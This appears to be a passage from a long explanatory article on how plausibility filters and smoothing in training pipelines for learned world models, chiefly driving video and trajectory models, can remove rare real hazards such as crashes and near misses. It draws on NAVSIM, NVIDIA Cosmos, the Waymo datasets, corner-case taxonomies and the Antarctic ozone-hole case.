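# Plausibility filtering and rare dangerous events in learned world models

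## Learned world models, plausibility filters and rare hazards

A learned world model is a computer model that predicts how a scene or system will evolve, often given a proposed action. It learns this from recorded data, whereas a traditional simulator relies on equations and rules written by people. Companies that build self-driving cars and robots fit such models to video and sensor logs, and weather researchers fit them to decades of atmospheric records. Developers increasingly use these models to check whether a car or a robot is safe. Before training, they usually clean the data, partly by removing motion that looks impossible. Some real accidents also look impossible, and if the cleaning removes them, the model may learn little about the events that matter most in a safety check.

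In a street clip recorded at ten frames per second, a tracked pedestrian might appear to jump two metres between frames. That is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, which is faster than anyone can run. The most likely explanation is a tracking error, in which the software loses one pedestrian behind a van and attaches the same label to another person two metres away. But a car may also have hit the pedestrian. Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues (2010), in *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, studied 37 injured pedestrians and found collision speeds from 28 to 93 km/h, with a mean of 49.5, and a body thrown forward can take on much of the car's speed. *Analysis of craniocerebral injury in facial collision accidents* reconstructs a crash at 44 km/h that threw the pedestrian 19.5 metres. A filter has to distinguish a tracking error from a collision, usually from the coordinates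 alone. At 30 frames per second, the same jump would imply 216 km/h, and an error would be nearly certain.

Real pipelines use fixed limits for this decision. Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, cleaned pedestrian and vehicle tracks from two American intersections for a model that predicts traffic conflicts (not a world model, but built from the same kind of data). They discarded jumps of more than five metres between frames at 30 frames per second, then any pedestrian observation faster than 3.0 metres per second. They chose the speed limit to keep quick reactions such as a dash out of the road, but a pedestrian thrown at 44 km/h moves at about 12 metres per second, four times the limit. The full clean-up, which also drops short and broken tracks, kept 9.6% of the observations at one site and 15.2% at the other. *PeRoI* (2025), a dataset of people walking near robots, leaves out "teleportation"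 between frames and anything above 2.7 metres per second because it was meant to cover only walking. The limit is sensible for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone trains a model on such data and later uses it to study crashes.

An artefact is a record that looks strange because of a sensor, tracking or labelling error. A hazard is a real event or situation that can lead to serious harm, however rare. A plausibility filter is any rule, score or reviewer that removes data for looking physically, statistically or visually implausible. Its makers nearly always intend it to remove artefacts, and with good reason. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 22.81% of the trajectories in Argoverse 1, a widely used driving dataset, depart from the nominal sampling rate. Tracks labelled as five seconds long actually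 last between 4.81 and 25.64 seconds. If a 25-second walk is treated as lasting five seconds, the pedestrian's calculated speed is five times too high. A model trained on such records without filtering would learn motion that never happened.

### Inputs, outputs and uses

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of a world model that covers most designs. The model compresses the history of observations and actions, *h*, into an internal state *z*. Given *z* and a candidate action *a*, it outputs a probability distribution over the next state and the next observation, and sometimes over rewards, costs or events such as a collision. A rollout is one future that the model generates from this distribution, either all at once or step by step, with each prediction used as input for the next.

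*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a driving video model built by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The model generates a 25-frame video from a single camera image, the car's intended path (a position and heading for each future moment) and, optionally, boxes that mark where other road users will go. Without the boxes, the model has to generate other road users' motion itself, and this is when gaps in what it has learned about hazards show. Waymo's model, described in *The Waymo World Model* (2026), also accepts scene layouts and plain-language instructions, and generates lidar (laser range) data along with the camera view.

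A weather model predicts later states of the atmosphere from the present one. It takes no proposed action as input, so it falls outside Wang and colleagues' stricter definition, but it otherwise does the same job. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting states to get an ensemble, a set of rollouts whose spread indicates uncertainty. In one test in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) generated 15-day rollouts with 50 ensemble members per tropical cyclone.

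Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of world models, one of which is planning. The model generates a future, or rollout, for each of several candidate actions, and a scoring rule picks among them. If no collision appears in the rollout, driving on scores as well as stopping. The Wisconsin group tested this kind of planning with a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a research van. In the frames where the dummy had begun to enter the van's path, the scoring rule chose braking 100% of the time with rollouts from the group's model and 30% of the time with rollouts from Vista, an earlier driving world model.

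A world model can also be used to train a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes training from evaluation by function, since the same architecture can be used to train one particular policy or as reusable infrastructure for testing many. The finished policy may never use the world model on the road, but it keeps any errors it learned from the rollouts.

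Developers can use the rollouts to evaluate driving policies. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), Xiaomi's engineers ran six versions of a policy in their model and found that the rankings for hazardous lane changes and late braking matched those from real-vehicle tests. They also train policies in a simulator built on the world model, which raises a point that Wang and colleagues make about independence. A hazard missing from both the training simulator and the test will not show up as a failure in either. Success in one use also does not guarantee success in another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a model can improve planning scores without being a faithful simulator.

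### Where implausible material comes out

Developers can remove implausible material from the training data, from generated data before reusing it, or from a rollout while the model is sampling it.

NVIDIA's pipeline in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) filters training clips by amount of motion and excludes physically unrealistic content. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model for evaluating robot policies, penalises training clips in which the apparent motion of the image accelerates sharply. A glass that hits the floor also changes speed sharply, so this score alone does not distinguish a glitch from an impact.

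The same difficulty arises with synthetic clips. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) uses a vision-language model to check generated driving videos for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and breaks in continuity, and discards the videos it flags. This catches real defects, but it could also remove realistic crashes, because a car changes shape when it crumples on impact.

Several methods remove implausible outputs during sampling. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces WMReward, which scores candidate videos for physical plausibility during generation and steers towards higher scores. *SPAR* (2026) uses best-of-N selection, generating several complete videos and keeping the one with the best physical score. An older traffic simulator shows most directly how such filtering can also discard realistic hazards. *The 2nd Place Solution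 for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) generated six possible paths for every road user. Choosing the most probable paths led to unrealistic collisions, so the method marked every pair of paths that came too close and looked for a combination with few such pairs. This probably made ordinary traffic more realistic, but the rule does not distinguish realistic collisions from unrealistic ones.

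Removal from the training data is the main concern here because it is the hardest to undo. An engineer can switch off a sampling filter and recount the hazardous events in the output, or review the rejected synthetic clips. But a model trained without the crash clips has to generalize from other data to simulate a crash.

### Measuring blindness

Blindness is a model's tendency to give a real hazard far too little probability, or to replace it with a harmless outcome. It can be measured in two ways.

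One standard is hazard frequency across rollouts. An evaluator starts *N* rollouts from a representative sample of ordinary situations, counts the *k* that contain the hazard, and compares *k/N* with the real-world rate over the same exposure. A ratio of 0.1 means that the hazard appears a tenth as often as it should. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) apply this standard to simulators in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, where they ask for "distribution-level accuracy" on safety-critical events. Checking it takes many rollouts. If a hazard occurs in one situation out of 100,000, 10,000 rollouts of a perfect model contain 0.1 such events on average, so finding none proves very little. A simulator can also meet the standard without having learned the frequencies from its data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles,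 Part I* (2026) accepts that a simulator built on ordinary driving data may get the rate of dangerous events wrong, and adjusts the probabilities of human error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. That is a reasonable repair, but the resulting match is no evidence of what the model learned from its data.

The other measurement starts from scenes where danger is already visible and counts how often the model generates the right outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses 100 dashcam scenes, all of which ended in a collision involving the filming car. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of scenes, GEM, another published model, in 12%, and the Wisconsin model in 86%. This figure, called collision recall, has to be read alongside the false collision rate, since a model that crashed every car would score 100%. On 50 harmless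 clips from the same accident collection, the false collision rate was 2% for Vista and GEM and 8% for the Wisconsin model. Each model received a single still image, which shows where the other car is but not how fast it is moving, so some misses are excusable. They can hardly all be excused this way, because the Wisconsin model reached 86% with the same input. However, that model had trained on the same collection, where 78% of the training clips show a crash.

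The two measurements are related. Write *D* for a dangerous lead-up, such as a van pulling across the road, and *H* for the harm that may follow. If harm always has such a lead-up, then

P(*H*) = P(*D*) × P(*H* | *D*).

Hazard frequency estimates the left-hand side. Collision recall tests the last term, using cases where the harm occurred. A model can generate lead-ups at the right rate but have nearly all of them end safely. It can also handle a threat well once it is visible, but almost never generate one.

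### Four causes of one symptom

A low score on either measurement shows that a model misses a hazard, but the failure could have at least four causes.

Hazards are rare, so a set of logs may contain only a few examples or none. A larger set of the same kind would help, but where collecting more is impractical, developers sometimes create the missing events. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026), for example, mixes real driving with simulated collisions and off-road departures.

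Data collection also favours safe outcomes, because the drivers and safety operators who record the data brake and swerve. The logs therefore contain dangerous lead-ups, but these nearly always end safely. This is survivorship bias, and it distorts P(*H* | *D*) in particular. More data of the same kind does not help, because another million kilometres by careful drivers mostly adds more examples of vans pulling across the road without causing harm.

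Filtering also removes hazards that were recorded. Even the Wisconsin study, which aimed to put accidents back into the training data, began with 8,815 accident videos for training and removed those that failed quality filtering, were too short or lacked annotations. It took one crash clip from each remaining video and ended with 6,194 clips, so about 30% of the videos were removed. Quality filtering accounts for at most that share, since the count combines all three reasons. If the filter penalizes blur and camera shake, it will remove the most violent impacts disproportionately.

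Finally, models smooth extremes even when the extremes are in the data. Suppose a storm will strike one of two towns with equal chance, bringing winds of 50 metres per second to one and 20 to the other. A model that minimises squared error forecasts 35 for both, so neither forecast shows the severe winds. Newer weather models generate separate possible futures instead of an average, which should avoid this, but they can still underestimate extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, a Google DeepMind model, placed cyclones better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, but that FGN and the related model GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds. The training data included cyclones, but it may be partly responsible, since ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which both models trained, itself understates the strongest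 cyclone winds. Models of driving video have a similar problem because a standard training objective weights every part of the picture equally, so road and sky count for far more than a pedestrian who fills a small patch of it.

Each kind of evidence about blindness therefore needs to be checked for which cause it isolates. Wang and colleagues note that a final collision cannot by itself establish which part of a system failed first. The Wisconsin comparison mixes several causes. Accident videos supplied both the rare events and the bad endings, and the researchers also changed the training objective to put more weight on other road users, which works against smoothing. The rise to 86% is strong evidence that blindness can be reduced, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show the effect of filtering, because nobody put the rejected videos back. Isolating the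 effect of deletion requires training the same architecture twice, with the same objective and the same recordings except that the chosen events are left out of one run. Even this only approximates a plausibility filter, because withholding every strong cyclone is a more complete removal than a speed limit that excludes some crashes and lets others through.

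## What published data pipelines remove, and why

Developers can delete a clip or trajectory that looks wrong, repair it (usually by smoothing the motion), give it less weight in training, or keep it and attach a label. If it records a real crash, deletion removes the crash permanently, smoothing can turn it into something like firm braking, and down-weighting means the model sees it less often. A label leaves the record unchanged, so someone can still train on it later. Most published pipelines combine several of these methods, and their developers rarely report enough to show how many real hazards they lose along with the errors.

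### Video world models

NVIDIA has described three generations of data cleaning for its Cosmos models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a filtering step that removes clips "of little value" for building a world model. About 30% of clips survived that first pipeline. NVIDIA then made the filters much stricter, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* reports that about 4% of more than 6 billion clips survived. The filters score each clip for visual appeal, amount of motion, overlaid text, technical distortion and editing effects such as a video within a video. A vision-language model then checks the remaining clips. Most of the removed footage is probably poor or repetitive.

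NVIDIA's examples of the "physically unrealistic phenomena" it excludes are video games, cartoons and synthetic patterns, so the rule should leave film of real accidents alone. The ordinary quality filters are a bigger threat to crash footage. Dashcam film of a crash is often brief, with the date and speed printed across the picture, and the pipeline drops anything under five seconds before it scores quality. For driving, however, NVIDIA used a separate collection of about 3.1 million clips, skipped the vision-language check and adjusted the other filters. It also added physics videos of shattering glass and colliding balls, so the final data contain some abrupt impacts.

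NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) relies more on labels, applying about 100 artefact tags to its video. It rejects clips with major faults, such as split screens or rotated pictures, but keeps and flags those with motion blur, text overlays or compression noise. A blurred clip of a crash is therefore more likely to reach the first stage of training, although later stages use stricter filters. NVIDIA also keeps failed robot episodes so that the model can learn what happens when an action goes wrong. It filters camera-motion data more strictly, removing clips in which the estimated camera path jitters too much. A violent impact could also cause such jitter.

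*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) is the most relevant pipeline here because NVIDIA built this world model to test driving policies in rare and dangerous situations. Its engineers discard any sequence with jumps in the car's own recorded path, high uncertainty in the automatic labels of other objects, or disagreement between predictions. They don't report the thresholds or the share of sequences removed. The first two rules could easily remove footage of hazards. A lorry hitting the car from the side could cause a jump in its recorded path, and an automatic labeller is likely to be unsure about an overturned lorry or a person lying in the road.

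To limit the loss, the OmniDreams team reviews flagged clips in a search and viewing tool and gives extra weight to rare weather, construction zones, vulnerable road users and complicated interactions. The extra weight helps only if filtering has left rare clips in the data, and the team doesn't report how many hazard clips its reviewers saved from removal. Some accident scenes were kept, since the 5,000 clips held out for testing include them. NVIDIA lists them under rare infrastructure, next to tunnels and railway crossings, which suggests they show roadside wreckage more than collisions in progress.

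Other developers use similar filters but treat borderline clips differently. *AlayaWorld* (2026) keeps a clip only if it passes all six classes of checks, which include temporal consistency and camera shake. If each class wrongly rejected 10% of real crash clips, independently of the others, only 53% would remain. *Kairos* (2026) removes some blurred clips and down-weights others, then favours clips that carry a lot of information about control, which should include near misses. Its safety screen for internet footage is meant to exclude violent material but could also remove some serious accidents. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British self-driving company Wayve, balances its data over combinations of features, so that rain at night, for example, gets its own share.

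Outsiders can seldom inspect the clips that a pipeline rejects. *VidaForge* (2026) is a partial exception, because it shows rejected clips beside their scores. One clip fails the visual-appeal threshold of 0.1 with a score of 0.05, and another passes with 0.30. To remove near-duplicates, the pipeline keeps 20% of each group of similar clips, rounded up, which leaves two of six street-market scenes. The examples show how the rules work, but they are too few to show how often the rules remove hazards. In commercial driving datasets, even the accepted clips are usually private. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the weights of its driving policy Alpamayo 1 but not the 80,000 hours of curated driving used to train it, which NVIDIA had probably selected from more than a million hours.

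### NAVSIM and the driver's bad moments

*NAVSIM* (2024) is a widely used benchmark that tests driving policies on short recorded scenes, and researchers also train on its data. It leaves out every scene in which the recorded human driver scored below 0.8 on the benchmark's own scoring system. This filter is meant to ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution and to remove labelling errors, such as badly placed boxes around other cars. *NAVSIM* also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction.

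The score is

*S* = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *EP* + 5 *TTC* + 2 *C*) / 12.

*NC* is zero if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, and *DAC* is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. *EP* measures progress along the route. *TTC* is zero if the car would hit something within a set time by continuing straight at its current speed. *C* measures comfort, using limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

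A collision or a trip off the road gives a score of zero, so the rule removes the scene. It also removes scenes where a near miss brings *TTC* to zero, because the driver then scores at most 7/12, or 0.58, even with perfect progress and comfort. If hard braking brings *C* to zero, the driver stays above 0.8 only with a progress score of at least 0.92. The average among human drivers in the training scenes is 0.88, and a driver with that progress score would get 0.78, so the rule would remove the scene. A misplaced box and a genuine near miss lower the score in the same way, so besides cleaning up labels, the rule removes many of the moments in which a real driver got into trouble.

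Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, checked whether the published data match this description. They scored the human driver in all 103,288 training scenes and found 34 that scored below 0.8 even under the most lenient reading of the formula. Of these, 33 failed on time to collision and 20 on collisions. The developers may have used a slightly different threshold, but near misses by the human driver are almost absent from the data. The released code contains only the finished list of scenes, so it is harder to establish how many near misses the filter removed.

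A second NAVSIM rule rewrites labels instead of deleting scenes. GTRS, a driving planner, learns to score 16,384 candidate paths for each scene. If the human driver fails a check, the program that produces the training labels marks all 16,384 paths as passing it. The rule was meant to avoid penalising sensible rule-breaking, such as leaving the lane to get round an obstacle. Guo and colleagues found that it changed labels in 12.2% of the training scenes, mostly for lane keeping. In these scenes, the human drivers' greatest distance from the centre of the route was typically 1.43 metres, compared with 6.09 metres for the failing paths that were marked as passing.

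Most of those paths still failed some other check, which limits the damage. When Guo and colleagues restored the original labels and trained GTRS a little further, lane keeping improved modestly, by 2.5 to 3.5 points, on test scenes of the affected kind, but successive plans became less consistent and the overall score showed no clear difference. GTRS is a planner, not a world model, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how a rule for handling awkward data affects a trained driving system.

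### Why developers filter

Raw trajectory data often show physically impossible motion. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) cites several studies in which accelerations calculated from unsmoothed tracks frequently exceeded plausible limits under normal driving. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) gives an example from NGSIM, an American collection of vehicle tracks extracted from traffic video, in which a car appears to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second.

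Very small errors can cause this. Acceleration depends on how position changes across three successive frames, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃:

*a* = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*².

If a tracker misplaces a car by 10 centimetres in the middle of three consecutive frames, at ten frames per second, the calculated acceleration is wrong by 2 × 0.1 / 0.1², or 20 metres per second squared. That is about twice the hardest braking that ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. A model trained on such tracks would learn to reproduce these false accelerations, and anyone who used it for safety testing would see emergencies caused by tracking errors.

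Errors in labels can be just as misleading as errors in position. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a public collection of road users' movements recorded by Waymo's cars. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes a queue of cars that appears to set off through a red light, though the recorded signal is more likely to be wrong. A traffic model trained on this record without correction would learn to run red lights. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, cite a finding that 71.7% of the dataset's signal states are unknown or missing.

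The scoring software can also introduce errors. Guo and colleagues regenerated the GTRS labels for 4,992 scenes on a newer Intel processor, and no scene fully matched the published labels because a numerical library used a different routine on that chip. When they forced it to use the older routine, 4,991 scenes matched. NAVSIM users had already reported a score of zero on one machine and reasonable scores on another. A filter that relies on such scores could delete an ordinary scene because of the computer used to score it.

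Real collisions are so rare that tracking errors can produce many more false ones. If one clip in 100,000 contains a real collision and one in 1,000 contains a false one, false collisions outnumber real ones by a hundred to one. A model trained on the unfiltered clips would then learn about collisions mostly from tracking errors. Adding back everything the filters removed would therefore be a poor remedy, and the loss of a real hazard has to be weighed against the many errors the same filter removed.

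Some plausibility rules carry little risk of removing real hazards. Before studying how cars brake to a stop, Zhang and colleagues dropped any episode in which the gap between two cars changed by more than 30 metres in a tenth of a second. That implies a relative speed above 300 metres per second, which no road accident produces. They also dropped episodes with acceleration above 10 metres per second squared, a limit that keeps nearly all emergency braking but would exclude most impacts. Together the two rules removed less than 1% of episodes and made no significant difference to the summary statistics. The acceleration limit suited a study of braking but would be a poor choice for a model that has to simulate crashes.

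### What smoothing does to hard braking

Smoothing seems safer than deletion because it keeps the clip. It also makes labels more accurate on average. Waymo labels its motion dataset with software that uses both earlier and later frames to estimate where an object was. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared these automatic labels with those of three extra human labellers on five recordings and found similar accuracy. A simpler detector and tracker, of a kind that can run in a moving car, made much larger errors.

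A smoothing method that removes false jolts also weakens real ones. If a driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared for half a second and the software averages over one second, the peak falls to 4, which looks like firm but ordinary braking. A crash that takes 10 metres per second off a car's speed in a tenth of a second has an average deceleration of 100 metres per second squared. The same smoothing reduces this to 10, which looks like an emergency stop. In both cases, the smoothing preserves the total change in speed but spreads it over a longer time. If the averaging window is centred on each moment, the car also seems to start braking up to half a second early, so the driver's reactions look faster than they were.

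Waymo's data processing is proprietary, so how much it removes is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared the Waymo dataset with tracks of driverless taxis and surrounding traffic that they had filmed from a helicopter over Phoenix in January 2023. They used 775 stops in the Waymo data to calculate how likely each small change in speed and spacing was, and applied these probabilities to 38 stops from Phoenix. The average probability of a change was 0.63 in Phoenix and 0.75 in the Waymo data, and five of the Phoenix stops fitted very badly. The comparison somewhat favours the Waymo data, because the probabilities were calculated from the same stops that gave the 0.75 average. Further tests that allowed for measurement error in the helicopter tracks gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Waymo data contain too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking.

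Smoothing is one possible reason, but the Waymo recordings also date from before 2021 and come from several cities, and the software that drives the taxis has changed since then. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. The result is therefore weak evidence about smoothing, though it is a good reason to check the dataset before using it to study dangerous events.

A cleaner test would smooth the same recording by different amounts and count the hard-braking events that remain. Earlier traffic research came close. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) measured how the overall variance of acceleration depends on the width of the smoothing window, but that variance covers all driving, most of it gentle. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) found that smoothing over as much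 as one second left the fitted parameters of car-following models essentially unchanged. This is reassuring for ordinary traffic but much less so for hazards, because half a second of violent braking has little influence on parameters fitted to a whole journey.

### Integrity and coverage

In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues separate two requirements for training data, integrity and safety-relevant coverage. Integrity means that a record is authentic and still has its intended meaning, so that a timestamp gives the right time and a box labelled "pedestrian" contains a pedestrian. Safety-relevant coverage means that the data include the rare conditions from which a model can learn where safe operation ends. They point out that removing every statistical outlier would fail the coverage requirement, because an emergency stop or a half-hidden pedestrian can be an outlier too.

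Integrity and coverage can conflict. NAVSIM's single cut-off at 0.8 improves integrity by removing scenes with misplaced boxes, but it also removes near misses, which reduces coverage. Reporting only the improvement in label quality would make the filter look better than it is. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to report how many good records a filter rejects as well as how many faults it misses.

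Their advice is to "retain and label rare, physically plausible hazards" and to isolate records whose source, timing or meaning nobody can verify. New data should stay in a separate store until someone has checked it. The model should also receive an estimate of how reliable each observation is, instead of a cleaned-up value that hides the uncertainty. For example, if a system rejects a camera image because it conflicts with the measured wheel rotation, the log should keep both the image and the reason for rejecting it. An engineer can later work out whether the camera failed or the car skidded.

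This is a design principle, not an experimental finding. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on labelled hazards predicts danger better than one trained on filtered data. The coverage studies they cite are about how to collect or simulate more varied experience, not what happens to records after collection.

The principle also leaves open the hardest step, deciding which strange records are physically plausible. A speed limit for pedestrians wrongly rejects records of people thrown by a car. Comparing sensors, which Wang and colleagues also recommend, is more promising. In a real impact, the car's accelerometer, cameras and wheel sensors should all register something at about the same moment, whereas a tracking error often affects only the calculated position of one object. The comparison works best when the recording car is itself in the crash. If it only films a collision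 across the street, its accelerometer registers nothing, and the decision has to be based on the cameras and lidar. Public datasets that contain only processed tracks lack the sensor data for either check.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

The best-known story about a filter hiding a real danger is that of the Antarctic ozone hole. In the popular version, a NASA satellite measured the hole for years, but its software discarded the low readings as errors, and British scientists discovered the hole with an old instrument on the ground.

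In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply in the southern spring. October averages had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but NASA had not yet announced a decline.

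But the software had kept the readings. It flagged values below 180 units as suspect because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) and reported the account of Richard McPeters, of NASA's ozone processing team. In 1984, the team noticed a sudden increase in low values from October 1983. They decided that the values were real and submitted a paper to a conference for the following summer, but Farman and colleagues published first. The NASA scientists later said that checking had been difficult because a ground instrument at the South Pole wrongly gave readings of about 300 units. In 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues used the satellite record to confirm the decline and show that it extended across the region.

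The case supports labelling suspect readings instead of deleting them, since the NASA team could go back to them and find that they were real. Labelling does not guarantee prompt attention, however. The team took months to notice the pattern, and a faulty reference instrument then made the correct readings look doubtful. The ozone hole was also easier to check again than a crash usually is, because it covered a vast area and returned each spring. A crash in a driving log may last half a second, and if a reviewer dismisses it as a tracking error, no later recording of the same event will correct the mistake.

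## Corner-case taxonomies and the hazards that resemble data errors

Since 2019, researchers in automated driving have tried to classify corner cases, which are relevant situations that a system's training or design does not lead it to expect. Their taxonomies are conceptual, and most of the researchers wanted to help engineers find unusual footage, not to study data cleaning. But the categories show which hazards resemble data errors.

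### Prediction error as a definition

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as the presence of a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. Much of the later work starts from this definition. All three conditions have to hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path is a relevant object in an irrelevant location. Danger that the system can predict doesn't count either, because Bolte and colleagues assume that the car will then act adequately.

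Bolte and colleagues also proposed a detector. One neural network predicts the current camera frame from the last few, and subtracting the real frame from the prediction gives an error for every pixel. A second network labels each pixel as road, person, car and so on. The detector then checks whether the error falls on a relevant object near the car's future path and gives the frame a score between 0 and 1. This first version counted only eight movable classes as relevant, from people to bicycles, so a fallen tree would not qualify.

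The predicting network is a simple world model, and its prediction error measures surprise. Bolte and colleagues wanted to use the score to give warnings in a car on the road and to search large recordings for unusual scenes, where high-scoring clips would be stored and used for training.

### Five levels, then more sensors

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopt that definition in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* and sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by the expected difficulty of detecting them.

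Pixel-level cases affect the image itself, as when the setting sun blinds the camera. In domain-level cases, the surroundings change but the kinds of object stay the same. A system trained in continental Europe meets such a case in Britain, where traffic drives on the left. An object-level case is an unfamiliar object, such as a bear in a residential street. In scene-level cases, familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number, such as a tree lying across the road or a demonstration in the city centre. Scenario-level cases only become apparent over a sequence of images, for example when a person steps into the road from behind a parked construction trailer.

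Breitenstein and colleagues subdivide the scenario level by danger and familiarity. Overtaking a cyclist is "risky" because the system has seen it before but it could end in a collision. Joining a motorway for the first time is "novel", meaning unfamiliar but harmless. The person behind the trailer is "anomalous", meaning both unfamiliar and dangerous. Surprise and danger are separate properties in this scheme, so a filter that measures one does not necessarily measure the other.

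Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021). They split the pixel level into hardware faults and physical effects, and grouped all the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. Some of their lidar examples are easy to mistake for faults. Black cars can disappear from the lidar data, and dust clouds can appear as objects. In a tracking program's output, a black car that vanishes looks much like a lost track, but the car is still there and the recording car could hit it.

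They also added a method layer for cases that depend on the model. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) explains these as failures that occur when a model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data were incomplete. An ordinary cyclist could be a method-layer corner case for a model trained only on motorways.

Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, turned the categories into an ontology, a machine-readable description of things and the relations between them. Its 100 classes cover road users, actions, triggers, weather and the corner-case levels. A designer scripts a scenario, and the software converts it into a file that runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A separate script has to add faults such as dead pixels during simulation. Engineers can use the ontology to produce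 a hazard without waiting for someone to record one, but a designer still has to think of it.

### Crashes and tracking errors in the same data

All these levels describe what a sensor sees, but many driving datasets contain only tracks. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) has a taxonomy for these datasets, with 31 categories based on what caused the unusual track and what data is needed to recognise it.

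Collisions and violent evasive manoeuvres show up as unusual acceleration in a road user's own track, so detecting them doesn't require a map or the tracks of other road users. Detecting a car that runs a red light requires knowing the state of the signal, because the car's track looks the same as if it had crossed on green.

The taxonomy has a separate row for recording errors, such as those caused by noisy motion sensors or failed camera tracking. Rösch and colleagues point out that the true movement behind such a record may have been ordinary. They can separate a crash from a tracking failure because they classify by cause, whereas a filter that receives only positions has to judge by the recorded movement.

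Sonntag, Vater and colleagues, in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection* (2024), found both data errors and real but unusual manoeuvres among the outliers in drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits. They cut 50,000 vehicle tracks into about 100,000 short segments and used a neural network to compress each segment into a list of numbers. A segment's outlier score was its distance to the tenth most similar segment. About 15 segments stood out. Two were data errors: one vehicle seemed to drive backwards at high speed, and another was recorded as two overlapping vehicles. Others showed real driving, including a lorry that gave up on leaving the motorway and drove slowly back from the exit lane, and a car that crossed several lanes and a solid line to stop on the hard shoulder.

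Deleting everything above that score would have removed two errors and around 13 real manoeuvres, not all of them hazards. When 21 developers of automated driving systems watched the high-scoring segments, their ratings were spread fairly evenly from normal to very unusual, whereas they mostly rated ten randomly chosen segments as normal. The recordings contained no accidents, so the study can't show how a crash would have scored.

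### Corner cases defined by the training data

In October 2025, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann objected in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the older categories rest on examples that people find difficult. For instance, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues argue that whether something is a corner case should depend on what the training data contain.

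They distinguish two distributions. The target distribution covers every situation that can occur in real driving. The observed distribution, *P*, covers the sensor records *x* and labels *y* that developers have collected for training. A new record from the real world is a corner case if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

that is, if the training data contain almost nothing like this combination of record and label.

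In a semantic corner case, the label and the part of the image that shows the object are both almost absent from the training data, but the image as a whole still resembles the training images. A bear on an ordinary street is an example. In a covariate corner case, the label is familiar, *P*(*y*) > 0, but the whole image has a probability close to zero, *P*(*x*) ≈ 0, such as an image of a pedestrian in fog for a model trained only in clear weather.

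Almost every photograph is unique, so the probability of an exact image is always tiny, and "close to zero" in the formulas has to mean far from the training images by some chosen measure. Schmidt and colleagues measure this partly by distance or density in a neural network's internal representation. Their definition covers only single records, and they leave events that unfold over time to future work. Risky but familiar scenarios fall outside both types because the difficulty is in how the car should behave, not in recognising what is there.

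Schmidt and colleagues note that a corner case stops being one as soon as developers add such data to the training set. By the same formula, data cleaning can create corner cases. If a filter deletes every clip of a snow-covered road, *P* for snow falls to nearly zero, and snow becomes a corner case for any model trained on the remaining clips.

### Which filter threatens which level

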